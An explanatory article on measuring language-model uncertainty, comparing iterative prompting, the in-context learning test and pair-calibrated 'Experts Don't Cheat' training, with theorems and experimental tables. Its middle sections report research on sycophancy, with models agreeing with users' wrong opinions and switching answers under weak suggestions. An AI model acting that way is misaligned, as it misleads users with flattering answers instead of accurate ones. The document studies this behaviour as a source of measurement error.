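The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, since it would remain even if we knew the right parameters. The mutual information I(Y; θ) represents epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average KL divergence of each parameter set's prediction from the average prediction, so it measures how much the predictions differ.

If two answers are independent once the parameters are fixed, the mutual information between them can't exceed I(Y; θ). To see this, compare two ways of calculating what θ and Y₂ together reveal about Y₁. Starting with θ gives I(Y₁; θ), and Y₂ then adds nothing. Starting with Y₂ gives I(Y₁; Y₂), and θ then adds an amount that can't be negative. The totals are equal, so

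I(Y₁; Y₂) ≤ I(Y₁; θ).

For the trick coin, I(Y₁; θ) and the mutual information between two flips are both 0.69 nats, because one flip identifies the coin. For the 80% and 20% coins, I(Y₁; θ) is 0.19 nats, while the mutual information between two flips is 0.07 nats.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses the same independence assumption to compare two ways of choosing which examples people should label for training. One maximises information about the parameters, and the other maximises information about the labels of inputs that matter to the user. In one example, as measurements move further from the region of interest, the information they give about the parameters grows without limit, while the information they give about predictions in that region approaches zero. So information about parameters can exceed information about answers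 by any amount.

Neither quantity is defined in terms of the truth. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes this criticism of the Bayesian measure, I(Y; θ), arguing that it only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove and that the estimate can be far off. A model's beliefs also need not match the process that generates the data. This criticism applies only partly to the pair bound, because independence is a fact about that process. But both measures can be zero if all the parameter sets share the same mistake.

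The Bayesian measure also needs a distribution over parameters. Liang and colleagues note that researchers cannot approximate one for large language models because the parameters are too numerous and often too hard to access. Iterative prompting avoids this problem by using a single model and changing the prompt. With one fixed set of parameters, I(Y; θ) is 0, but the copying model scores 0.368. The score therefore estimates Bayesian uncertainty only if the model responds to an answer in its prompt as a Bayesian learner would respond to a true observation. Under that condition, the score would be a lower bound on I(Y; θ).

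### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence gives different values depending on which distribution comes first. The epistemic uncertainty that Tomov and colleagues define is KL(q‖p), with the true distribution first, so it penalises a model for giving too little probability to true answers. The pair gap puts the model's distribution first, so it penalises a model for giving probability to answers that are rarely or never true.

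When the model comes first in the divergence, the gap is often infinite. *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (2018) defines the divergence as infinite whenever the first distribution gives weight to something the second rules out. Language models give nearly every text some probability, and truths that rule out some answers are common. If nobody ever answered cortisol, the guessing model's gap would be infinite, and the lower bound of 0.368 would be uninformative. The example used a truth of 99% and 1% to keep the numbers finite. When the truth comes first, the probability that models give to nearly every text helps keep the gap finite. Tomov and colleagues rely on this when they assign a probability of 0.01 to any true answer missing from a model's sample to keep their measure finite.

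The score can even exceed the error when the divergence is measured in the other direction. Suppose insulin is the only true answer, and a model says insulin 90% of the time and cortisol 10%, and always repeats whichever answer is in the prompt. The mutual information is 0.325 nats, but the epistemic uncertainty is only −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. The divergence for pairs is also 0.105 nats, since the model gives insulin–insulin a probability of 0.9. A tester who read the score as a minimum for epistemic uncertainty would overstate it about threefold. A positive score still means that the model's distribution over pairs is wrong, because the divergence in either direction is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one.

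### Answers outside the sample

Because the tester rescales the probabilities of the sampled answers, the bound holds for the rescaled distribution, which may differ from the model's own.

Suppose answers outside the sample have a tenth of the model's probability, whichever sampled answer is in the prompt. Ten samples would miss all of them 35% of the time. Suppose also that after rescaling, the two sampled answers behave as in the hormone example, so the score is 0.368. If putting an unsampled answer in the prompt would have no effect on the model, the mutual information over all its answers is 0.298. If the model would instead copy an unsampled answer as strongly as it copies the others, raising its probability to 0.9, the mutual information is 0.444. The tester can't distinguish these cases because the sample is the same in both.

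Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025) argue in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* that the missing probability is informative, and they propose using it directly as an uncertainty score. In their example, the model is asked where St. Peter's Basilica is, and a sample of its answers contains "vatican" and "vatican city". The model gives a probability of 0.8 to answers that start with "vatican", including those that continue with "city". Including the probability of the token that marks the end of an answer separates the two, giving 0.48 to "vatican" alone and 0.32 to "vatican city". This leaves a missing probability of 0.20 for all the unsampled answers.

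On 500 TriviaQA questions with the model Falcon 40B Instruct, this score predicted correct answers about as well as an entropy score did, and it still performed well with a single sample. When Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues left out the end token and normalised for length, it performed worst of the methods they compared, and it got worse as they added samples. Length-normalised probabilities need not add up to 1 over all possible answers, so subtracting the sampled answers' total from 1 doesn't give the missing probability. Sharma and David's length correction for programs has the same problem, because the bound then applies to a pair distribution built from altered probabilities.

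## Does a model copy an answer from its prompt because it does not know?

The lower bound on the pair gap holds regardless of why a model's answers depend on each other. To interpret a high score as ignorance, the tester must also assume that a model copies an answer from its prompt when it doesn't know the answer, and keeps to its own distribution when it does.

### Evidence from the next token of a text

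Ahdritz and colleagues examined this assumption on single tokens. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain how to continue it is missing a fact. The text "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, and even a perfect model would spread its probability over them. Ahdritz and colleagues expected models to copy a hint that supplied a missing fact and to ignore a hint about an open-ended sentence.

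They call their procedure the in-context learning test, after the ability of language models to pick up information from a prompt without any change to their parameters. It has four steps:

1. The tester gives the model a text and records the tokens it considers most likely to come next.
2. For each of these candidates, the tester writes a new prompt. It contains the text with the candidate added, then a document separator (a special token that marks the boundary between documents in the training data), then the text again without the candidate.
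3. The model computes its probabilities for the next token after each new prompt, and the tester calculates their entropy.
4. The lowest of these entropies is the score.

A low score means that at least one hint made the model nearly certain, which the tester takes as a sign of missing knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues also considered using mutual information, which would have made their test similar to iterative prompting. They chose the lowest entropy instead because changing the content of the hint made little difference to their results. Their score therefore doesn't show whether the model repeated the hint or became certain of something else.

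To test whether a language model can learn to copy selectively, the researchers trained a small one, with about 100 million parameters, on artificial questions. Each question was a string of bits. One bit gave its type, memorisable or random, and the others identified the question. The answer was a single bit. The researchers drew the answer to each memorisable question at random once and kept it, but drew a new answer to a random question every time. Some training prompts contained a solved copy of the question the model had to answer, so copying helped with memorisable questions but not with random ones.

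After training, they chose one question of each type for which the model gave both answers about the same probability. They then prompted the model with each question and an answer bit. On the memorisable question, the model moved towards that bit whether or not it was correct. On the random question, its probabilities did not change. Selective copying is therefore possible, at least when training rewards it directly and each question carries a marker of its type, which ordinary text lacks.

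Ordinary text also has no labels that separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so Ahdritz and colleagues took their labels from a larger model. They kept only tokens on which the small model was unsure, with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats) or between 3 and 4 bits. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was almost certain of the next token, and aleatoric if the larger model was about as unsure as the small one. They discarded the cases in between. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so the larger model could not recite them from memory.

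The table shows AUROC results for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen epistemic case above a randomly chosen aleatoric one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Small model | Larger model | Small model's entropy | Entropy alone | In-context learning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 30B | 3–4 bits | 0.52 | 0.71 |
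| 7B | 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 65B | 3–4 bits | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 30B | 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Entropy alone does poorly here by design, since all the tokens in a row have similar entropy. The last column shows that how easily the small model was swayed still distinguished the two groups better than chance, even though the model was about equally unsure in both.

The effect is modest. At 0.71, the test ranks about three pairs in ten wrongly, even though it was scored only on clear-cut cases. Ahdritz and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on the same task. With LLaMA 7B as the small model and 30B as the large one, a linear probe reached 0.94, so the small model's activations hold much more information about what is knowable than its copying does. With the 65B model as the source of labels, the probes' score fell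 from 0.93 to 0.83 when the researchers put the in-between cases back, and the copying test's score would probably fall too.

Some of the test's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Ahdritz and colleagues found that the test often went wrong where the larger model also lacked knowledge. For example, one text was about a sub-district in Yemen and its population. The larger model was unsure how the text continued, so the case was labeled aleatoric, but the test classified it as epistemic.

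### The separator and the failure on Pythia

The test depends heavily on the document separator. With LLaMA 7B and 30B, it scored 0.68 with the token that marks the beginning of a document, 0.62 with the token that marks the end, and 0.56 with no separator. (The main results give 0.71 for the same pairing, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.)

Ahdritz and colleagues explain this by how much one document helps predict another. If a fact is knowable, several documents in the training data should contain it, so another document that states it is good evidence. If many continuations are natural, one author's choice does not help predict another's. The separator makes the hint look like a separate document. Without it, the two copies form one repetitive document, and the most natural continuation is presumably more repetition, whatever the model knows.

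The test failed on Pythia, another family of open models. It scored 0.53 to 0.54 on Wikipedia text, no better than plain entropy, which scored 0.54 to 0.60. Pythia models tended to repeat any text in the prompt verbatim. Ahdritz and colleagues did not settle on a cause but suspect the document separators. Pythia's vocabulary has only an end-of-text token, while LLaMA's has separate tokens for the beginning and end of a document.

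Another comparison suggests that the signal partly reflects how suggestible the model is in general. When the researchers used random tokens as hints instead of the model's own top candidates, the test still scored 0.61. When they put irrelevant text between the hint and the repeated prompt, the test scored 0.64.

### When the prompt overrides what the model knows

Tomov and colleagues object that iterative prompting makes unrealistic assumptions. They draw on research into knowledge conflicts, in which the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, and cite Xie and colleagues and a survey by Xu and colleagues. If a model knows the right answer but adopts a false one from its prompt, its answer changes even though it isn't ignorant.

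*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) tested such conflicts in three models of one to two billion parameters. A false sentence that addressed the question directly, of the form "According to records, X was born in Y", almost completely overrode the models' knowledge. A vague sentence that mentioned Y as an entry in some official logs usually did not. These results show what triggers copying but not how common it is, because the researchers kept only questions on which a model could produce both the true and the false answer, and told the model to copy the answer from the context if one was there.

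The iterative prompting test uses the sentence "A possible answer to the question … is …", which lies between these two. It addresses the question directly but doesn't assert that the answer is true.

Larger models also follow false context. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, had a model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. They sampled 15 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Without a passage, the share of correct answers varied widely across questions, but with a misleading passage it was close to zero for a large part of them. When a model's answers to a question went from mostly right to mostly wrong, an uncertainty estimate based on its raw token scores stayed low, so the model was as confident in the false answer as in the true one.

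All this would wrongly raise the iterative prompting score, but only by a limited amount, because the tester inserts only answers that the model itself produced, and a model that knows the answer rarely produces a false one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 98% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time, and always copies whatever answer is in the prompt. Its score is 0.098 nats, against 0.693 for a model that is evenly split between the two answers and also always copies. The experiments on knowledge conflicts instead use prompts containing false answers that the models would seldom give unprompted.

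The limit does not prevent copying when a question has several valid answers. A model that has learned the names of both *Frozen* princesses can give either one, so it may copy whichever name the prompt suggests.

### Agreement with a suggestion

Many models agree with a user even when the user is wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. It hardly mattered whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. The effect is smaller when measured by how often answers change. In *Check My Work?* (2025), which simulated students asking for help, models changed their answers on up to 10–20% of questions when the user mentioned an option. They mostly switched to that option, and more capable models were less prone to do so.

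The form of the suggestion matters too. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of presenting a wrong suggestion. The most disruptive by far was a wrong answer that another model had written for the same exercise, and some of the strongest models, including DeepSeek V3.2, were highly vulnerable to it. The iterative prompting test also inserts text that a model wrote, but usually only a few words rather than a full justification.

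Any tendency to agree raises the score, because the model's next answer is more likely to match the one suggested. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) gives reason to think this tendency varies between questions, in which case raising the threshold would not fully correct for it. The study separates pure sycophancy, which is agreement that remains when the model is sure of its answer, from conformity that grows with its epistemic uncertainty. Both were higher when the suggested wrong option was highly plausible. When a test uses the model's own samples as suggestions, every suggestion is plausible to the model, and on a question with many valid answers, most are also correct.

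Models also give advice more weight than it deserves. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other option. In the condition described here, the prompt did not show Gemma its own first choice. A Bayesian reasoner should switch only if its confidence in its choice is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched far more readily:

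| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which a Bayesian switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than a coin flip, so its advice should have no effect. Across all accuracies, opposing advice reduced Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. Advice that agreed with Gemma's choice had close to the right effect, at 1.10 times the correct size.

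### Commitment to an earlier answer

In the same experiment, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes left Gemma's first answer visible in the conversation and sometimes replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was replaced. When the advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Leaving the answer visible also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information.

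In a simple task of picking the even number out of two, Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time when researchers had swapped it in for Gemma's own, so it wasn't copying blindly. The boost from seeing an answer also disappeared when the prompt credited that answer to another model.

If a tester simply asks again in the same conversation and counts changed answers, commitment makes a guess look like knowledge, because the model sticks to whatever it said. In iterative prompting, commitment raises the uncertainty score instead. The tester puts each sampled answer in the prompt, one at a time, and a model that sticks to each of them produces matching pairs. The standard prompt avoids most of this effect by not telling the model that the answer is its own. Putting the answer in the model's own turn would bring the problem back.

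Models also build on their own mistakes within a single reply. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the individual claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with eight billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Between these two models, the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. The larger models knew more, but their earlier claims had a stronger relative influence on what came next. If the same holds for short answers in a prompt, models that know more could depend more on those answers, which is the opposite of what the test needs.

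### Avoiding repetition

Models often vary their answers when they can see their earlier ones. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same multiple-choice questions 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in one conversation. When asked for a random digit in separate conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o said 7 about 70% of the time. In a single conversation, where it could see its previous answers, it gave each digit about equally often. An answer's B-score is its share of responses in separate conversations minus its share in the single conversation.

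The questions came in four kinds. The table gives the average share of GPT-4o's most frequent answer for three of them.

| Kind of question | Example | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Generate a random digit | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Preference | Which digit do you prefer? | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hard fact | What is the 50th decimal digit of π? | 0.68 | 0.39 |

On easy factual questions, such as which digit is the only even prime, the share hardly moved, so a stable answer was associated with knowledge. But a large shift did not necessarily mean that the model was ignorant of a fact, since the largest shift came on questions with no fact to know.

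When a user asks for a random digit, a model that answers 7 in 70% of conversations is far from the even distribution the user asked for. Its epistemic uncertainty, measured as KL divergence, is at least 0.79 nats, so the shift does accompany a real error. But GPT-4o corrected the error as soon as its earlier answers were in the prompt, which suggests that it had learned what a random digit requires but failed to produce one in a single attempt.

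*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) removed this complication by putting the true distribution in the prompt. Six recent models had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ten times in a row, and could see their previous choices. When each letter had a probability of one half, five of the models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with the 50% expected from independent choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected from independent choices.

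If a model had this habit in a two-answer iterative prompting test, and its first answers were evenly split, it would score between 0.19 and 0.64 nats even if it lacked no knowledge. However, Foster's prompt told the models that they were making a series of decisions, which encourages balancing. An inserted "possible answer" is a weaker cue to balance.

Copying and avoidance both raise the score, but they raise it most on different questions. The next table assumes a model that knows all the valid answers to a question, gives them equal probability, and should therefore score 0. In one column, the model repeats the answer in the prompt 64% of the time, the average rate of agreement in *When Truth Is Overridden*; in the other, it never does. In both columns, it spreads the remaining probability evenly.

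| Valid answers | Score if the model repeats the answer 64% of the time | Score if the model never repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

A model's tendency to avoid an answer suggested in the prompt matters most when there are few possible answers, because ruling out one of two leaves only the other. Its tendency to agree with the suggestion has its largest effect when there are many, because the suggested answer then rises from a small probability to a large one. A single threshold therefore can't correct for both tendencies.

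If a model avoids one of ten equally good tokens, the other nine keep its entropy high, and the in-context learning test correctly reports no missing knowledge. If there are only two good tokens, avoiding one makes the model certain of the other, and the test wrongly reports missing knowledge.

### Prompt wording

Small changes in wording can move a model's probabilities even when the meaning stays the same. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same biased coin to Llama 3.1 in four ways, some of which mention the probability of only one side. Flips were closer to the stated bias when the description gave both probabilities, but they deviated noticeably from it with all four descriptions. In Foster's experiment, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was supposed to choose a named letter half the time. It chose that letter in 35% of replies when the prompt listed it first and 67% when it was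 second.

A wording effect changes the iterative prompting score only if it depends on which answer is inserted. The test's prompt can easily cause such effects because it names one answer and leaves out the others.

The wording also determines how much a suggested answer should sway a sensible reader. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares prompts that present the same option as a user's bare belief, as the shared view of two independent experts, and as the result of a lookup tool. Experts who agree are strong evidence, and a bare belief is weak evidence. "A possible answer" is weaker still, so a perfectly rational model should barely react to it, even when it is guessing. It would then score about 0 and appear to know the answer.

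### Habits that lower the score

Some models almost ignore suggestions. DeepSeek 7B did about as well as the other models on Kumaran and colleagues' latitude questions, but it did not follow the adviser's answers. If it treated answers inserted into its prompt the same way, it would score near 0 on every question, even those it was guessing on.

A model that nearly always gives its most likely answer has the same effect on the score. When Foster asked models to give one letter with a set probability, such as one third, and let them reason first, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies where the probabilities were unequal. Models that answer like this would score 0, although their replies are far from the distribution in the prompt. Reasoning made this worse for Qwen3.8, raising its average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

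### Copying inside the network

Experiments on models' internal workings suggest that copying from the prompt and recalling a fact are partly separate processes. Much of this work concerns attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) examines how two older models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, choose between a true answer and a false one given in the prompt. A few heads largely determined the outcome, and those that favoured the true answer did so by suppressing the false one rather than promoting the true one. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirms that strengthening or weakening certain heads changes how often a model gives the true answer, but notes that earlier studies disagree about what each component does.

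Farahani and colleagues found that copying is easier to trigger than recall. They computed the difference between a model's activations when the context was relevant and when it was not, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model was answering. Adding three times the difference was enough to make a model copy an answer it would otherwise have ignored, and this worked at several positions in the input. Restoring recall required subtracting 30 times the difference, which worked only at the position of the false answer and made the model's text less fluent.

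If a slight push can make a model copy even when it knows the answer, copying alone is weak evidence of ignorance. Models also differ in how readily they copy. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and a rule running through the whole prompt implied another. About a third preferred the copied answer, and the models that followed the rule tended to be more accurate. A score of 0.3 nats may therefore mean different things for two models, even on the same question.

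According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), a model may repeat text because it lacks the knowledge to continue or because it has become overconfident in a repeating sequence. The test relies on the first cause, and the second is nearly its opposite.

### A reply to the objection

A defender of the test could accept that models copy for many reasons. The test only requires that, other things equal, a model copies more when it lacks knowledge, because the tester compares scores between questions and sets the threshold on questions with known answers.

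Several results support this weaker claim. In all of Kumaran and colleagues' conditions, Gemma changed its answer less often the more confident it had been at first. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* reports that conformity has a constant part and a part that rises with epistemic uncertainty. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tests models on coins and dice whose bias they can learn from examples in the prompt. Models without instruction training generally predicted the next outcome better than instruction-tuned ones, so the assumption may be more realistic for them.

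Tomov and colleagues' own measurements on TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, also support the defence. They used a concordance score, the chance that a method ranks two questions in the order of their true epistemic uncertainty. Iterative prompting scored between 0.69 and 0.90 across six models, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, although it did much worse on questions with several right answers. If copying were as erratic as the objection implies, the ranking on TriviaQA should have been poor too.

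But semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on the same questions, and iterative prompting did not beat it on any of the six models. This would be expected if the models copied at a roughly constant rate. If a model always copies the inserted answer, its iterative prompting score exactly equals its semantic entropy, so the second round of prompts adds no information.

The evidence on confidence has a similar gap. Kumaran and colleagues found that unsure models are easier to sway, but they used questions with one right answer, on which low confidence is missing knowledge. A model that knows four equally good answers to a question also has only 25% confidence in each. The finding doesn't show that a model that lacks a fact is easier to sway than one that knows several right answers.

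Ahdritz and colleagues made that comparison by holding the model's entropy roughly constant and varying the reason for it. Their AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 is the best direct support for the assumption. However, the result comes from single tokens and LLaMA models, depends on using the right separator, and disappeared on Pythia.

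## Can a model be trained so that the test is valid?

Ordinary training doesn't specifically encourage a language model to copy from its prompt only when it lacks knowledge. Johnson and colleagues therefore changed the training so that copying in those cases lowers the model's loss. Each training example contains an input and two true answers produced independently, for example by two people who label the same picture. The model predicts one answer from the input alone, then predicts the other from the input and the first answer.

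"Experts Don't Cheat" compares seeing a true answer during training to peeking at someone else's paper in an exam. A student who doesn't know the answer can improve a guess by peeking, while an expert gains nothing from it. A model that already has the right distribution over answers is like the expert, and one with the wrong distribution is like the student. After training, the tester replaces the true answer with the model's own and measures how much the model relies on it.

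### What calibration hides

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of outcomes. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical version of the coin problem, in which a model reads an X-ray and predicts whether the bone will need a cast. If the model predicts a 50% chance for each of a large set of scans, and half of those patients do need a cast, it is calibrated on those scans. This is true if every scan is ambiguous, but also if half the scans clearly show that a cast is needed, the other half clearly show that it isn't, and the model can't tell them apart.

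Johnson and colleagues define calibration in a way that makes this visible. A grouping function sorts inputs into groups that the model treats alike. The model is calibrated if, for some grouping,

p(y | x) = the average of q(y | x′) over all inputs x′ in the same group as x,

where q(y | x′) is the true probability of answer y for input x′. Any grouping will do, however coarse. A model that ignored the scans and gave every patient the overall rate of casts would be calibrated too.

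Second-order calibration also requires the model to report how the true probabilities vary within the group, as a table of covariances with one entry for each pair of answers. The entry for an answer paired with itself is the variance of that answer's true probability. For the X-rays, the variance of the probability of a cast is 0 if every scan is ambiguous, and 0.25 if half the scans clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly don't. The model that ignores the scans can still meet this standard if it reports the large variance that results.

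### Why pairs are enough

However, we can't observe q for a given scan, only answers drawn from it. With one doctor's opinion per scan, no amount of data can distinguish the ambiguous scans from the mixture of clear ones. A second, independent opinion on each scan tells them apart, just as flipping each coin twice distinguishes fair coins from the trick coins.

Theorem 3.2 in *Experts Don't Cheat* generalises this. For a single input, two independent answers y and y′ have the true probability q(y) · q(y′). A model that is calibrated on pairs gives the average of that product over the group. Subtracting the product of the model's separate probabilities leaves

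Σ(y, y′) = p(y, y′) − p(y) p(y′) = avg[q(y) q(y′)] − avg[q(y)] · avg[q(y′)],

and the right-hand side is simply the covariance of the true probabilities within the group. So a model that is calibrated on pairs is automatically second-order calibrated. The theorem also covers the reverse direction: every second-order-calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs.

Suppose half the scans in a group have a 90% chance of leading to a cast and the other half have a 10% chance. A calibrated model gives each scan a probability of 0.5 and gives the pair cast–cast a probability of 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. This is 0.16 more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.16 is the square of 0.4, the distance between 0.5 and the true probability for every scan in the group.

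The theorem matters because it replaces a question about unobservable probabilities with an ordinary prediction problem. A developer can train on the usual cross-entropy loss, which for a pair is

−ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | y₁, x).

A model can only minimise this loss by matching the true frequencies of pairs as closely as its view of the input allows. Training therefore pushes the model towards calibration on pairs but doesn't guarantee it, because real models have limited capacity and data.

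The answers do have to be independent. If a developer has only one answer per input and uses it twice, the model learns that the second answer always equals the first. Foglia and colleagues, who extended the method from labels to numerical predictions, prove in their Theorem 2.6 that the model's covariance then equals the total uncertainty, so the method can no longer separate the epistemic part from the aleatoric part.

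### Measuring error by how much the model copies

For a single answer y, let p(y | y) be the probability the model gives to y when y is already in view as the other answer. The epistemic variance is

V(y) = p(y) · [p(y | y) − p(y)].

If the model is calibrated on pairs, V(y) equals the average squared gap between p(y) and the true probability (Theorem 4.2), whereas mutual information gave only a lower bound. For the predictor that can't distinguish an 80% coin from a 20% one, V is 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09, which is the square of its error of 0.3.

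The variance also gives a confidence interval. For at least a fraction 1 − β of inputs, the true probability is within √(V/β) of the model's, where V is the variance. If a model gives 0.5 with a variance of 0.0005, then the true probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 for at least 95% of such inputs.

Variance is less useful for text, where even a good reply has a tiny probability and a squared error of any size looks small. For text, Johnson and colleagues use a ratio, which they call the cheat-corrected epistemic confidence:

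C(y) = p(y) / p(y | y).

Dividing by p(y | y) accounts for the part of a reply that the model can't predict even after seeing it, such as the choice between "It's" and "That is". For a model calibrated on pairs, C is between 0 and 1 and equals 1 only if p(y) is exactly right.

Take two models that each give the reply "That is 7" a probability of 0.08 when asked about a digit of π.

| Probability of the reply | Probability with the reply in view | C | V |
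|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.0576 |

Including the reply in the prompt barely raises the probability that the model with C = 0.8 gives it. That model's initial probability of 0.08 is low mainly because many other replies are also true. The model with C = 0.1 becomes ten times as likely to give the reply when the prompt includes it, so its initial 0.08 was low because of uncertainty about whether the reply was right.

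### A ceiling on hallucinations

Johnson and colleagues call a reply a statistical hallucination if its true probability is zero, meaning the experts that the model imitates would never give it. Such replies can include false claims, arithmetic mistakes and unsafe actions, but not errors that some of the experts make.

Their Theorem 4.5 bounds the rate. If the model is calibrated on pairs, and the system chooses its replies using only the model's probabilities, then the share of statistical hallucinations among its replies is at most 1 minus the average C. To see why, consider how the true probability q(y) varies over the inputs in a group. Its average is p(y), and the average of its square is p(y) · p(y | y). A standard result, Cantelli's inequality, limits how often a quantity with a known mean and variance can fall to zero. Here it gives

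share of inputs with q(y) = 0 ≤ 1 − p(y)² / [p(y) · p(y | y)] = 1 − C(y).

So at most 20% of the replies with C = 0.8 are hallucinations, and at most 90% of those with C = 0.1.

The bound is exact when the true probability takes only two values, zero and one other number. If "That is 7" has a true probability of 0.10 for 80% of the inputs in a group and zero for the rest, then p(y) is 0.08, p(y | y) is 0.10, and exactly 20% of such replies are false. But p(y) and p(y | y) are the same if the true probability is 0.12 for half the inputs and 0.04 for the other half, and then the reply is never false. This could happen if the model knew the digit but not how people usually phrase the answer. A low C can therefore reflect ignorance about phrasing, and the bound may be much higher than the real rate of falsehoods.

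Several ways of generating replies follow from the theorem if a developer will accept a hallucination rate of β. The system can draw one reply and abstain if 1 − C exceeds β, keep drawing until a reply has 1 − C of at most β, or search for the most probable reply that meets this threshold and abstain if there are none. Unlike the iterative prompting score, which covers a whole question, C applies to each reply, so a system can reject one reply and accept another to the same question. Computing C requires only scoring each reply twice, with no rule for deciding which replies mean the same thing.

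### Intervals for a badly calibrated model

These results assume the model is calibrated on pairs, which a developer can't take for granted. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues also provide a correction that works for any model, as long as the developer holds back a calibration set of inputs with two independent answers each.

For each input in the set, the developer codes the two answers, y₁ and y₂, as 1 for yes and 0 for no, then computes (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), where p is the model's probability of yes. Because the answers are independent, the average of this product is (q − p)², the model's squared error, even though q, the true probability of yes, is unknown. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the answers match 82% of the time, which gives 0.25, and differ 18% of the time, which gives −0.25. The average is 0.16, or 0.4². Using a single answer twice in this example would give 0.25 whatever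 the value of q.

The developer then divides each product by the variance V that the model reported, or by a small floor ε if V is lower. An average ratio of 1 means the reported variances are about right, and a higher average means they are too small. Let γ be a high-confidence upper limit on that average. The true probability is then within √(γ · max(V, ε)/β) of p for at least a fraction 1 − β of inputs (Theorem 4.6).

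Barber proved in 2020 that this is impossible with only one answer per input. Without assumptions about the data, an interval for the true probability would have to include 0 or 1 nearly all the time, so it could almost never show that a coin is close to fair. A second answer per input removes this obstacle, but the method can need a lot of data. Johnson and colleagues used a million calibration examples in their illustration. When they set the floor very low, the intervals became too wide to be informative, and when they set it very high, every input got an interval of the same width. The guarantee is for inputs drawn at random, so the intervals may be less reliable for some kinds of input than for others.

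### Ambiguous images

The first large experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten classes by more than 50 people. The model had to predict what fraction of people chose each class, so it should spread probability across classes for images that people found ambiguous. Johnson and colleagues first trained on 50,000 other images with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested on the other half. The network output a 10 × 10 table of probabilities for pairs of labels. The researchers forced the table to be symmetric and added a penalty for violating the positive semidefinite condition, because without the penalty the models sometimes overfitted and reported negative variances.

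The main measure was second-order calibration error. The researchers sorted the reported variances into 100 bins and compared the average variance in each bin with the actual average squared error. They also built a harder version of the task by splitting each class into three arbitrary subclasses, which added aleatoric uncertainty, and applying the same shuffle to the centre pixels of every image, which made the images harder to learn without removing information.

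| Method | Calibration error | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Calibration error, harder task | Reported variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-trained, distance-aware network | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair-trained, standard network | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.134 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
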